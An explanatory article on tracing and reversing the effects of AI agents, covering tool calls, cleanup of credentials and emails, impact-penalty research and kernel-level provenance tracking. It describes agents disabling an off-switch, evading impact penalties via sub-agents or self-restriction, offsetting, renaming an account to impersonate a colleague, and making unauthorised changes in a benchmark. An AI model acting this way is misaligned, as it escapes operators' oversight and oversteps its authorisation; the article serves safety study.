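# Can everything an AI agent does be traced and undone?

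## What an agent leaves behind, and what it means to undo it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, which are pieces of software that read files, run commands, query databases or send messages. These calls can change things directly, whereas a chatbot's answer changes nothing until somebody acts on it. Many of the changes outlast the session. A file stays on the disk, an account keeps its permissions, and a customer remembers an email. When an agent makes a mistake, somebody has to find all of its changes and reverse the ones that should not stand, and it is not obvious that anyone can do either completely.

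### How a tool call works

The model itself only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's models, describes a loop between the model and the application around it:

1. The application sends the model a task and a list of tools, with the inputs that each tool accepts.
2. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and fills in the inputs, such as a command to run.
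3. The application runs the operation.
4. The application sends the result back to the model, together with the conversation so far.
5. The model requests another operation, and the loop repeats, or it finishes.

OpenAI describes much the same flow for its own models, and there too the developer's code executes the call.

This arrangement makes tracing easier because most actions pass through software that the operator controls, and that software can log or refuse each request. Some tools run on the model provider's servers instead. With Anthropic's hosted web search and code execution, the operation has usually finished by the time the operator's application sees it.

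A log can also record a request without recording all of its effects. For example, an entry may show that the model sent a request to run a script and that the script returned "done", but not that the script started three other programs, one of which is still running.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's epistemic state (its context, beliefs and gathered information) from the world state that its actions have changed. Software can always roll back the epistemic state by cutting off the end of the conversation, but it can only partly roll back the world state, depending on the action. For example, if an operator rewinds an agent to a point before it emailed a customer, the customer still has the email even though the agent's context no longer contains it.

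### Side effects, footprints and boundaries

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) illustrates side effects with an agent that knocks over a vase in its path. An objective that covers only the task implicitly gives no weight to anything else in the room. A side effect, in this sense, is a change the agent causes that is not part of the task.

Programmers use "side effect" more broadly, for any change that code makes outside itself, wanted or not. Anthropic uses the broader sense when it lists sending an email, writing a file and updating a record as actions with side effects. The narrower sense is more useful for a cleanup, since nobody wants to reverse the work they asked for. An investigator also needs a term for the whole, the causal footprint, which is everything that differs because the agent acted, including the intended results. The difference is relative to some baseline, such as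 the state of the world had the agent done nothing.

The footprint also needs a limit, because effects lead to further effects without end. An email leads to a phone call, for example, and the call takes up a support worker's afternoon. An analyst therefore sets a boundary by specifying the systems and the period within which effects count.

Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, does this formally, as part of a proposal to insure agents one action at a time. Chen's boundary names things like a legal entity, a rolling time window and a category of action. A contract lists the external components that matter, among them financial ledgers, databases, messages to third parties and security permissions. Write $s^{\text{ext}}_{t+1}$ for the state of those components after the agent's next step. An action $a$ then bears side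 effects, in the programmers' sense, if

$$P(s^{\text{ext}}_{t+1} \mid do(a)) \neq P(s^{\text{ext}}_{t+1} \mid do(\text{nothing}))$$

for at least one listed component. In words, taking the action makes some outcomes more or less likely than doing nothing would. Chen adds a further condition: the agent cannot reverse the change freely and at once, on its own, within time and cost limits that the contract sets. That condition suits an insurer, who need not price a change that the agent can take back for free. It suits an investigator less well, because an agent that could have reversed a change may not have done so.

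When a company sets a boundary for what to undo, anything its agent did outside that boundary goes uncounted and remains in place. If the boundary is a single server, for example, the cleanup does not cover the emails the agent sent.

An external effect is an effect on a system or person that the agent's operator does not control. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question over a company chat. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner". Restoring the agent's own state would not change the name back, because the chat service stores it. The renaming counts as an external effect if a supplier runs that service, in which case the operator may have to ask the supplier to change the name back. If the operator runs the service, an administrator can quickly do so.

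### An example: moving the customer records

Suppose a company tells an agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent writes export files and a script to a server's disk, and starts a background process that copies the records. It schedules a job to repeat the copying every night, to include records that arrive late. The agent creates a service account, which is an account for software rather than for a person, so that the job can reach the new database. It also issues an access key, a secret that proves the account's identity. It starts another agent, called a sub-agent, and instructs it to check the records. The sub-agent saves its own copy of them to compare against. Finally, the agent emails 40 customers whose addresses look incomplete and asks them to confirm their details.

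The company explicitly asked only for the records in the new database. It would probably accept the copying process as part of the job, but probably not the emails, though it didn't specify in its instruction what else was acceptable.

| Effect | Where it lives | Who can see it | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export files and script | The server's disk, plus any backups made since | Users with read permission; administrators | The files' owner or an administrator; for backups, whoever runs them |
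| Copying process | The server's memory | Users who can list the server's processes | The user account that started it, or an administrator |
| Scheduled job | One user account's job table on the server | That user; an administrator who looks under that user's name | The same people |
| Service account | A project in the company's cloud | Staff whose role lets them view such accounts | Staff with an administrator role for service accounts |
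| Access key | Public half with the cloud provider; private half in a file that can be anywhere | Staff with the right role see that the key exists; nobody sees every copy of the file | A key administrator can delete the key; only the holder of a copied file can delete that copy |
| Sub-agent's copy of the records | The sub-agent's working folder or storage | Whoever can open that storage | The storage's owner, if the owner knows about the copy |
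| 40 emails | The company's sent folder and 40 outside mailboxes | The recipients, their mail providers, anyone they forward to | The company, for its own sent copies; the recipients, for theirs |

Several rows are more complicated than they look. On a Linux server, the nightly job would be stored in a crontab, a table of commands and times that belongs to one user account. Vixie and Dean's manual page *crontab(1)* (2019) warns that revoking a user's right to schedule jobs does not stop existing jobs. They run until somebody removes the table, and removing it saves a backup copy in a cache folder.

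The cloud account can also be hard to clean up completely. Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* says customers may lose track of which account serves which purpose. Deleting an account does not immediately delete its role bindings, the entries that gave it permissions. They stay in the access policy with the word "deleted" in front of the account's name. They are residue, which is whatever remains of an agent's effects after a cleanup. These bindings are fairly harmless, because a new account with the same name does not inherit the old permissions.

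The key is more troublesome. According to Google Cloud's *Create and delete service account keys*, by default a key never expires, and its holder can move or rename the private key file.

According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding tool, a sub-agent works in its own context, with its own permissions, and returns only a summary. This keeps search results and file contents from filling up the main conversation, but it also means the second copy of the customer records may never appear in the first agent's log.

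The effects in the table are of five kinds. The files and the sub-agent's copy are stored data. The copying process and the nightly job are activity. The account and the key are authority, which changes nothing by itself but lets a program or person make changes later. The emails are information that other people now have. The sub-agent is delegated work, which can produce any of the other kinds.

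*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep state between sessions, similarly separates triggers (the conditions under which an agent acts unprompted), credentials, and external commitments such as payments and messages. According to the survey, external commitments "often have no literal undo, because the agent does not own them".

Activity and authority are the urgent kinds because they are open effects, meaning operations or resources that can still change something after the agent has stopped. They also depend on one another. If an administrator kills the copying process, the nightly job starts another. If she deletes the job, the key still opens the database. If she deletes only the key, the job stays in its table and fails every night.

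### Restoration, compensation and stopping

People use "undo" for three different operations, and an announcement that a company has "reverted" an agent's changes could refer to any of them.

Restoration returns the affected state to exactly what it was before the action, often from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the system's state. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for it. A full record of the prior state must exist. Whoever restores that state must already have the authority to do so without another person's help. And no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. If the agent edited a private settings file and the company had saved the old version, all three hold. An audit log alone might meet the first requirement but not the other two.

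Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it, such as a refund. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of sending a cancellation message after an erroneous notification. The recipient ends up with both messages and, if the cancellation is understood, a correct belief. Whether that is good enough depends on what the people involved will accept. Waghmare and Sufi ask for explicit conditions on the cost of a compensation and on the residue it leaves, because having a refund or delete command does not show that all the consequences are under control.

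Stopping an agent prevents further effects but does not undo earlier ones. Killing the copying process, for example, leaves the copies it has already made. Stopping is usually the right first step in an emergency, but it is easy to mistake for a full reversal because the visible activity ends.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) usefully proposes describing an undo by its consequences as well as by the command someone ran. Reverting a local file does not retract a release, and cancelling a tool call does not remove data the call has already copied.

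Deleting **the access key** only stops further use, and may not stop all of it immediately. Google Cloud notes in its reference page for the deletion command that deleting a key does not revoke short-lived credentials already issued from it, so a program that obtained one shortly beforehand can keep working for a while. The deletion also takes time to reach every server. The security company Aikido measured delays of about five seconds for this type of key and up to 23 minutes for another type.

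Deleting the key restores the service account's list of keys to what it was before the agent issued this one, but it doesn't undo what anyone read with the key in the meantime. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) makes the related point that "a leaked credential cannot be unread". That matters less for the credential itself than it sounds, because revoking a key makes it worthless to whoever has read it, but customer records can't be revoked. If somebody used the key to read 10,000 names and addresses, the company can warn the customers and perhaps pay for some protection against fraud, which is rather weak compensation for an exposed home address.

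Deleting the key also has effects of its own. Deletion is permanent, so if a legitimate program has come to rely on the key, deleting it causes an outage. Google Cloud recommends disabling a key first and deleting it only once it is clear that nothing needs it.

Restoration would mean removing the emails from all 40 customers' mailboxes before anyone reads them. Outlook can recall a message only if the recipient hasn't opened it and both sender and recipient have work or school accounts in the same organisation. The customers are outside the organisation, so recall fails for all 40. Microsoft says that a message sent from its consumer service is "out of your control". The "Undo Send" button there only delays sending by up to 30 seconds and can't retrieve a message once it has left.

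Even a successful recall would not undo the delivery if a customer had already read the message. Waghmare and Sufi classify intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, whether or not somebody can delete the stored copy.

Stopping helps only while some of the 40 emails are still queued. After that, the company can compensate by sending a second email that explains the mistake, but this adds 40 more external effects and may reach customers who never opened the first.

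### Four questions in one

Whether everything an agent does can be traced and undone is several questions, and the customer records show where each one is hard to answer.

1. **Can anyone define the effects?** A customer receives the email and phones the company, and a clerk corrects her record by hand. Whether that correction belongs to the agent's footprint depends on the boundary and the baseline, and sensible people could choose differently.
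2. **Can anyone record them?** The application's log holds the agent's requests. It need not hold the programs that a script started, or the copy that the sub-agent saved.
3. **Can anyone reverse them?** For the settings file, yes. For the emails, the company can only compensate.
4. **Can anyone show that they are gone?** An administrator can list the service account's keys and see that none remain. She has no comparable list of the places to which somebody may have copied a file.

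Answering one of these questions well does not answer the others. The company may have a perfect record of all 40 emails and still be unable to take any of them back. It could remove the files, the process and the nightly job from the server by wiping and rebuilding it, even if nobody had recorded them. And it can delete the access key and confirm the deletion, but it can't find out by searching its own systems whether a stranger still has the customer records.

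## Measuring an agent's effects against a world without it

AI safety researchers were trying to define an agent's effects well before language models could call tools. They mostly worked with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward specified by its designer. To protect the vase in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the designer could subtract points for breaking it, but would then need separate penalties for harming the carpet, the cat, and so on.

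The alternative is to subtract points for change in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $a_t$ is the agent's action, and $r$ is the reward for the task. The state $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline, $d$ measures how far the actual state is from it, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that distance is penalized.

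This formula penalizes side effects and intended effects alike, and relies on the task reward to outweigh the penalty for effects the task requires. An agent that has to make an omelette will still break eggs, because it can't earn the reward any other way. If it only has to cross a room, it will walk around a vase in its path, because the shortcut that breaks the vase saves too little to offset the penalty.

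The designer has to choose a baseline and a measure of distance, and a bad choice of either can teach the agent something unwanted.

### Three baselines

The obvious baseline is the starting state, $s_0$. Krakovna and colleagues test it in a small grid world where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The agent is rewarded for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Once the person has eaten the sushi, nobody can return the world to its starting state. A penalty for departing from that state therefore gives the agent a reason to take the dish away. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

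The agent that moved the customer records would have the same problem. While it works, clerks add new customers and correct old addresses. Each change takes the database further from its starting state, so the agent could lower its penalty by locking the clerks out. Restoring the whole database from a checkpoint is a similar mistake, because it erases the clerks' work along with the agent's.

The inaction baseline, $s_t^{(0)}$, is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent receives no penalty for letting it happen. But this baseline fails in another environment, where the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking the vase off. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counts as a deviation and the agent is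 penalized for it at every step. After collecting its reward, the agent can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt to break, which is called offsetting.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, $s_t^{(t-1)}$, to prevent this. The baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had behaved as it did up to the last step and then done nothing. The agent is penalized once for lifting the vase. After that, the vase is on the floor in the baseline too, so leaving it there adds no penalty for the agent to offset.

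In its simplest form, this baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline also has the vase on the belt, so it breaks there too. Krakovna and colleagues therefore use inaction rollouts, which simulate both worlds forward with the agent doing nothing in either, and compare the two at every later step. A nightly copying job needs the same treatment, because it has copied nothing a minute after the agent schedules it.

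Doing nothing can also be a poor standard. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road with coffee in the car. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes and the coffee spills, so the agent is not penalized for spilling the coffee while driving normally. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related reference point that Kosoy proposed in 2021, the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human. Kosoy's proposal concerns how well an agent performs rather than how much it changes the world, but on a winding road a human driver is a better default than no driver.

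### When the agent should not put things back

Offsetting matters for cleanups as well as for training. Suppose a company asks an agent to rescue 500 invoices that a faulty job will delete at midnight, and the agent moves them to safety. An instruction to return everything to how it would have been without the agent would then require deleting the invoices. The company wants to reverse only some of the agent's effects, and the baseline doesn't show which ones.

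Operators do want an agent to offset some of its effects, however. If the agent created a temporary access key to move the invoices, it should delete the key afterwards. The inaction baseline gives it a reason to, since the agent is penalized at every step while the key exists. The stepwise baseline, which protects the invoices, removes that reason. It penalizes the agent once, for creating the key, and deleting the key doesn't reverse the penalty. If the deletion also counts as a change, the agent is penalized again.

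Both cases involve a change followed by its reversal. They differ in whether the operator wanted the change to last, and somebody has to supply that fact about the task.

### Three measures of distance

The simplest measure asks how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues first define the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$:

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

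Here $\pi$ is a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy takes to get from $x$ to $y$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over chance events. The discount $\gamma_r$ is a number above 0 and at most 1, which makes distant states count as less reachable. If $\gamma_r = 1$, then $R$ is simply the best available chance of ever getting there. **Unreachability** is

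$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$$

**Relative reachability** looks at every state the world could be in, and takes the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \max\big(0,\, R(s'_t; x) - R(s_t; x)\big)$$

The sum runs over all $N$ possible states $x$. Because of the maximum with zero, states that have become easier to reach do not cancel out the losses.

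**Attainable utility** replaces states with goals. The designer picks a number $K$ of auxiliary reward functions, which are goals the agent is not actually pursuing, and measures how much the agent's ability to pursue them has changed:

$$d_{AU}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \big|V_i(s_t) - V_i(s'_t)\big|$$

$V_i(s)$ is the most reward the agent could collect from state $s$ onwards if it pursued goal number $i$ as well as possible.

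A box in a square room illustrates the differences. The room's floor is four squares by four, and the box starts on one of the four middle squares. The agent can push the box but can't pull it. From the middle, the agent can push the box to any square in the room. Once the box touches a wall, the agent can't get behind it to push it away, and can only slide it along that wall. Once the box is in a corner, it stays there. The agent can always walk around the box, so only the box's position matters. Nothing else in the room moves, so the starting state and the inaction baseline are the same.

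The attainable utility measure here uses four auxiliary goals: the box in the middle, against the north wall, in the south-west corner, and in the south-east corner. Each has a value of 1 if the agent can still achieve it and 0 if it can't. With no discounting, the three measures give the following results.

| Where the agent pushes the box | Squares it can still occupy | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
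|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another middle square | 16 of 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Against the south wall, away from the corners | 4 of 16 | 1 | 12/16 = 0.75 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Into the south-west corner | 1 of 16 | 1 | 15/16 ≈ 0.94 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Unreachability is insensitive to magnitude. It is the same for the wall and the corner, because the agent can't return the box to the middle from either. One irreversible action brings the maximum penalty, so further damage doesn't increase it. For example, an agent that has sent one email it can't recall gets no additional penalty for sending the other 39.

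Relative reachability does better, but its score isn't proportional to the damage either. In a room of vases that the agent can break but not mend, each broken vase halves the number of arrangements that remain possible. One broken vase therefore scores 0.5, two score 0.75, and ten score 0.999, so the hundredth adds almost nothing.

Attainable utility depends on which goals the designer picks. If the only auxiliary goal were to have the box in the south-west corner, pushing it there would not reduce attainable utility in this example. Victoria Krakovna told the podcast AXRP (2021) that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values. The box example supports her view because the calculation gives all 16 squares equal weight, while the owner of the room may care about only one of them.

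### What happened in the grid worlds

Krakovna and colleagues combined each baseline with each measure and trained a simple learning agent on every combination. For each penalty, they tried eight values of $\beta$ and kept the one that performed best. They also gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing.

| World | Unwanted behaviour | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
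|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Taking the dish off the belt | Relative reachability and attainable utility fail | All pass | All pass |
| Vase | Putting the rescued vase back | All pass | Most versions fail | All pass |
| Box | Pushing the box into a corner | Unreachability fails | Unreachability fails | Unreachability fails |

Unreachability passes the sushi test with the starting-state baseline only because the agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always at its maximum and has no influence. In the vase world, the versions that reliably pass with the inaction baseline are those that don't penalize reversible moves. Lifting the vase then incurs no penalty, so the agent has nothing to offset.

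Relative reachability and attainable utility with the stepwise baseline passed all three tests. Krakovna and colleagues call this a bare minimum rather than a solution, since there may be other bad incentives that nobody has thought to test for. Exact relative reachability is also impractical outside toy worlds because it requires computing the reachability between every pair of states.

Turner and colleagues' method in *Conservative Agency*, attainable utility preservation, avoids that calculation. It changes the agent's reward to

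$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda \, \frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

$R(s,a)$ is the task reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing. $Q_i(s,a)$ is how much of auxiliary reward $i$ the agent could collect if it took action $a$ now and then acted to maximize that reward. The denominator turns the change into a proportion, so the scale of the auxiliary rewards doesn't matter, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

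The hope is that goals overlap, so an agent that stays able to pursue arbitrary goals will probably also stay able to pursue the one its designers had in mind. For example, breaking a machine makes it harder to build many different things. Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random, and as few as five were enough to avoid side effects in their grid worlds.

They tested the method in five worlds. In one, the agent could disable its own off-switch. Shutdown would destroy the agent's ability to pursue any goal, so disabling the switch greatly increases that ability compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage this, so the formula penalises gains too. Only the full method, with stepwise inaction, rollouts and a penalty on changes in both directions, passed all five tests. Relative reachability, in its earlier form with the inaction baseline, failed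 the off-switch and vase tests. With $\lambda$ above 1, the agent never reached the goal.

### SafeLife

A grid world with a single vase is much simpler than a company's computer systems. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent can disturb a pattern just by walking near it, and the disturbance can spread. The paper described side effects as a large, unsolved problem and said that both relative reachability and attainable utility needed more research before they could work in such worlds.

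*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested attainable utility preservation in the game with a single auxiliary goal, which was close to meaningless. A small neural network, trained on views from random exploration, reduced each view of the board to one number, which served as the reward for that goal. The researchers counted side effects as damage to green cell patterns, which the task reward ignored. The table compares the agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without the penalty.

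| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, few green cells nearby | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build grey cells, more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Build grey cells while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

These results are mixed, but impressive for a penalty that contained no information about green cells. They are most encouraging in the last task, where the world keeps changing by itself. An agent penalized for every cell that differed from the starting state usually earned no reward there, although it had done well on side effects in the static tasks. In a separate test, a high enough penalty weight made the attainable-utility agent stop moving.

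To evaluate the agent, Turner and colleagues compared the final green cells with a baseline of those that would have existed had the board evolved naturally. They could do this because the game is a simulation that can be rerun without the agent, unlike events at a company.

### Learning which changes are permanent

The measures so far need a model of what would happen if the agent did nothing. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019) tried to do without one in *Learning the Arrow of Time*. They started from the fact that people can usually tell whether a film is running backwards. Vases break but don't reassemble, so states with more broken vases tend to come later.

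They let an agent act at random, recorded what happened, and trained a function $h$ to give higher scores to later states. In particular, training maximises the average of $h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t)$ over the recorded steps, with an extra term to stop the scores growing without limit. If the world moves between two states equally often in both directions, their scores come out the same. If it moves only one way, the later state scores higher. The agent's reward then becomes

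$$\hat{r}_t = r_t - \beta \cdot \max\{h(s_t) - h(s_{t-1}),\, 0\}$$

where $r_t$ is the ordinary reward and $\beta$ is again the weight. A hundred broken vases scored about a hundred times as much as one, so the measure doesn't flatten out as relative reachability does.

The method has limits, several of which Rahaman and colleagues point out. The scores depend on whose behaviour the function learned from. If the recordings came from a craftsman who mends pottery, the function would learn that broken vases come before intact ones. Random behaviour avoids that bias, but an agent acting at random may never reach the situations that matter. Equal scores also don't guarantee that a change is reversible. And since the formula compares each state with the one before, it penalizes the agent for irreversible changes that other people make, which again gives the agent in the sushi example a reason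 to interfere.

### Escaping the penalty through a sub-agent

Stuart Armstrong raised a more basic objection in a 2020 post, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. Attainable utility measures what the agent itself could do, so if the agent builds a second agent, the second agent's abilities may not count.

In his example, an agent earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button, and the reward shrinks with every turn of delay. Under the inaction baseline, with a penalty on gains in ability, the agent is penalized if it becomes better able to reach a red button than it would have been by standing still. It starts eight squares from the red button, and the direct route to the blue button would bring it closer. To avoid the penalty, it has to take a winding corridor, which takes 28 turns.

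But some robot parts are lying next to the agent. If the agent assembles them, the new robot can walk straight to the blue button in nine turns. The agent itself is still eight squares from the red button, so it incurs no penalty. Building the robot is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 19 turns and triggers no penalty itself. However, the agent must give up some control. If it could order the robot onto the red button, its own ability to get that button pressed would have grown, and it would be penalized.

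The stepwise baseline makes the problem worse. Once the sub-agent is running, the first agent can do nothing forever, and because doing nothing is the baseline, the penalty is zero whatever the sub-agent does. The first agent would still be penalized if switching on the sub-agent changed the first agent's own abilities, but it can avoid this by programming the sub-agent to stand still for its first two turns. Adding rollouts in which the first agent does nothing restores some of the constraint, leaving the first agent about as constrained as it would be under the inaction baseline.

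Armstrong's general point applies even without sub-agents. An agent can evade a penalty on what it could do in future by restricting its own future actions. If the agent in the example disabled its ability to turn while walking, it could go straight past the red button without ever being able to press it.

Several people proposed repairs or replies:

- **Use relative reachability with the inaction baseline.** A broken vase makes the same states unreachable whoever broke it, so the sub-agent's damage still counts. Armstrong concluded that this combination largely survives his argument. However, the inaction baseline brings offsetting back in the versions that also charge for reversible changes.
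- **Drop the comparison with doing nothing.** A commenter on Armstrong's post considered this and saw a danger in it: the agent would gain a reason to stop humans from getting too good at the auxiliary goals, because the penalty doesn't distinguish humans from sub-agents.
- **Penalise gains in the agent's ability to do its own task.** Turner suggested this, reasoning that an agent gains power in order to pursue its own goal, so a trick that hides the gain would also defeat its purpose. Armstrong replied that the agent could time the construction so that building and pausing had the same expected value at every turn, and could then do nothing for free. Turner largely accepted the underlying problem but expected better designs to solve it. Other critics objected that this version no longer protects the vase, since breaking it needn't affect the agent's ability to do its task.

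The objection has become more practical since 2020. Armstrong imagined an agent that builds a helper to evade a penalty. Today's language-model agents routinely start sub-agents with no such motive, and a measure that covers only the main agent's abilities would still leave out what the sub-agents do, as with the one that kept its own copy of the customer records. The straightforward remedy is to count a sub-agent's effects as the main agent's own, but that requires knowing which sub-agents exist and what they did.

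### Use with language-model agents

Work on these penalties has continued at a modest pace. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopted the stepwise inaction baseline for the usual reasons: it penalizes the agent only once for each action and never for inaction.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends attainable utility preservation to agents that can't see the whole state of the world. The penalty is the change in the value the agent expects from each auxiliary goal, given its beliefs before and after acting. Keeping this penalty low is the fourth of five objectives in strict order of priority, below obedience, access to the off-switch and honesty, and above the task. Nayebi proves a bound on the probability that such an agent violates a safety property, including when it creates further agents.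 The work is theoretical, and it treats doing nothing as leaving the world unchanged, which is rarely true of a database that other people use.

The closest thing to a practical use is a method for supervising a strong model with weaker ones. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the penalty but replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from smaller language models. An action is penalized more the further its scores are from those of a cautious default, and the weight of the penalty rises after each violation and falls after safe actions. In one text-based game, ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 10.9%, and the average reward fell from 54 to 49.

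Overman and Bayati therefore measure a shift in the overseers' scores rather than a change in the world. A side effect that no overseer notices adds nothing to the penalty. This weakness may be unavoidable, since nobody can calculate how reachable every state of a company's cloud account is. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly considered the possible effects of a language-model agent's actions when evaluating the agent, rather than when training it.

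### A number or a list

Reinforcement learning needs a number to subtract from the reward, and all of these measures produce one. A designer can use that number to see which of two plans changes more, and an operator could perhaps use it to decide which runs to look at first. But a relative reachability of 0.94 doesn't record which object moved, where it was before, or who can put it back, and quite different changes can produce the same figure.

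*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) takes the other approach and counts side effects one at a time. Its benchmark gives an agent 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The researchers built the tasks from 47 templates, and each template fixes which changes the user has authorised. If $W$ is the set of changes the agent made and $A$ the set of authorised ones, including minor bookkeeping, the side effects are

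$$W \setminus A$$

meaning everything in $W$ that is not in $A$. Each entry records the tool, the action, the item it changed, the fields affected, and whether the change reached somebody outside the organisation. In one task, the user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent also comments on a linked internal ticket. The comment goes on the list.

Across 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, agents made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, where the benchmark counts any change as unauthorised until the agent asks what the user meant. When the request was clear, 4.1% of successful runs still included an unauthorised change.

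This list is far more useful for a cleanup than a penalty would be, and it avoids the problem with the rescued invoices because it marks authorised changes. But it doesn't show how much harm a change did, and somebody has to decide in advance what counts as authorised. The list is complete only because every change in the simulated office is made through a tool call that the benchmark can read. On a real server, the list will leave out anything a script does after the tool call that started it, unless something on the machine recorded it.

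## Recording processes and files on one machine

After an agent starts a script, none of the script's activity passes through the agent's tools. To know what the script did, an operator has to monitor the machine as well as the agent.

### What the agent's own log contains

Developers usually log an agent by adding recording code to its tools. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) describes a thorough version of this method. It adds prompts, model calls and tool runs to W3C PROV, a standard provenance format that describes entities (such as files), activities (such as running a program) and the people or software responsible. A developer puts a one-line label above each tool's code and wraps the model in a recording layer. The system then records the inputs and outputs of each tool run and links them to the prompt and model response that led to it.

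The test case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A language model chooses the control settings for each layer, partly based on its earlier choices, so one bad decision can affect many later layers. An engineer could use the provenance graph to trace a faulty layer back to the decision that caused it, then find the other layers that decision influenced.

This is far better than a plain list of tool calls, but it only covers tools that somebody has labelled. Suppose the agent moved the customer records with a script it had just written, `copy.sh`. The record would include the command that ran the script, but not the copying process or the export files, because nobody had added recording code to the script.

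### The kernel's view

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the memory, the disk and the other hardware. Ordinary programs have to go through the kernel to open a file or start another program, and each such request is a system call. On Linux, `read` and `write` move data in and out of files, `fork` duplicates a running process, and `exec` loads a new program into a process. A new script has to make the same calls as any other program, so a recorder in the kernel can observe it without any preparation.

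On Linux, eBPF makes it practical to record processes and files. An administrator loads a small program and attaches it to a kernel event, such as the start of a process. The kernel first checks, among other things, that the program will finish and use only valid memory, then runs it whenever the event occurs. The monitored programs need no changes.

The result is a stream of events from every program on the server. Somebody still has to work out which events trace back to the agent.

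### Four rules for passing on a mark

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, do this by marking the agent's process and passing the mark on to whatever it may have influenced. They use four rules:

1. When a marked process starts another process, the new process gets a mark. It keeps the mark if it then loads a different program.
2. When a marked process writes to a file, the file gets a mark, and keeps it if somebody renames the file.
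3. When an unmarked process reads a marked file, the process gets a mark.
4. When a marked process ends, its parent process gets a mark.

Only successful operations count. If influence passes from item $u$ to item $v$, all four rules come down to the same update:

$$\tau_v^{\text{new}} = \tau_v^{\text{old}} \lor \tau_u$$

Here $\tau$ is 1 if an item has a mark and 0 if it doesn't, and $\lor$ means "or". No event removes a mark.

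The table shows how the rules apply to the customer records. The agent works through a shell, a program that runs commands. It schedules the nightly job with `crontab`, a program that edits job tables. The totals include processes that have since ended.

| Event | Rule | Newly marked | Total marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator starts the agent | Starting point | Agent process | 1 |
| The agent starts a shell | 1 | Shell | 2 |
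| The shell writes `copy.sh` | 2 | `copy.sh` | 3 |
| The shell runs `copy.sh` in the background | 1 | Copying process | 4 |
| The copying process writes an export file | 2 | Export file | 5 |
| The shell starts `crontab` | 1 | `crontab` process | 6 |
| `crontab` saves the nightly job | 2 | Job table | 7 |
| `crontab` ends, and then the shell ends | 4 | Nothing, as their parents already have marks | 7 |
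| The server's scheduler reads the job table | 3 | Scheduler | 8 |
| At 2 a.m. the scheduler starts the job | 1 | Nightly job | 9 |
| The job reads `copy.sh` | 3 | Nothing, as the job already has a mark | 9 |
| The job writes a second export file | 2 | Second export file | 10 |

The third rule matters most here because the scheduler has been running since the server started and does not descend from the agent. A record of only parent and child processes would stop at `crontab`, and the nightly job would look like the scheduler's own work. The mark reaches the nightly job through the job table.

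The fourth rule adds nothing in this example. It covers short-lived helpers that fetch something for the process that started them. Agent-Warden's test includes one such helper.

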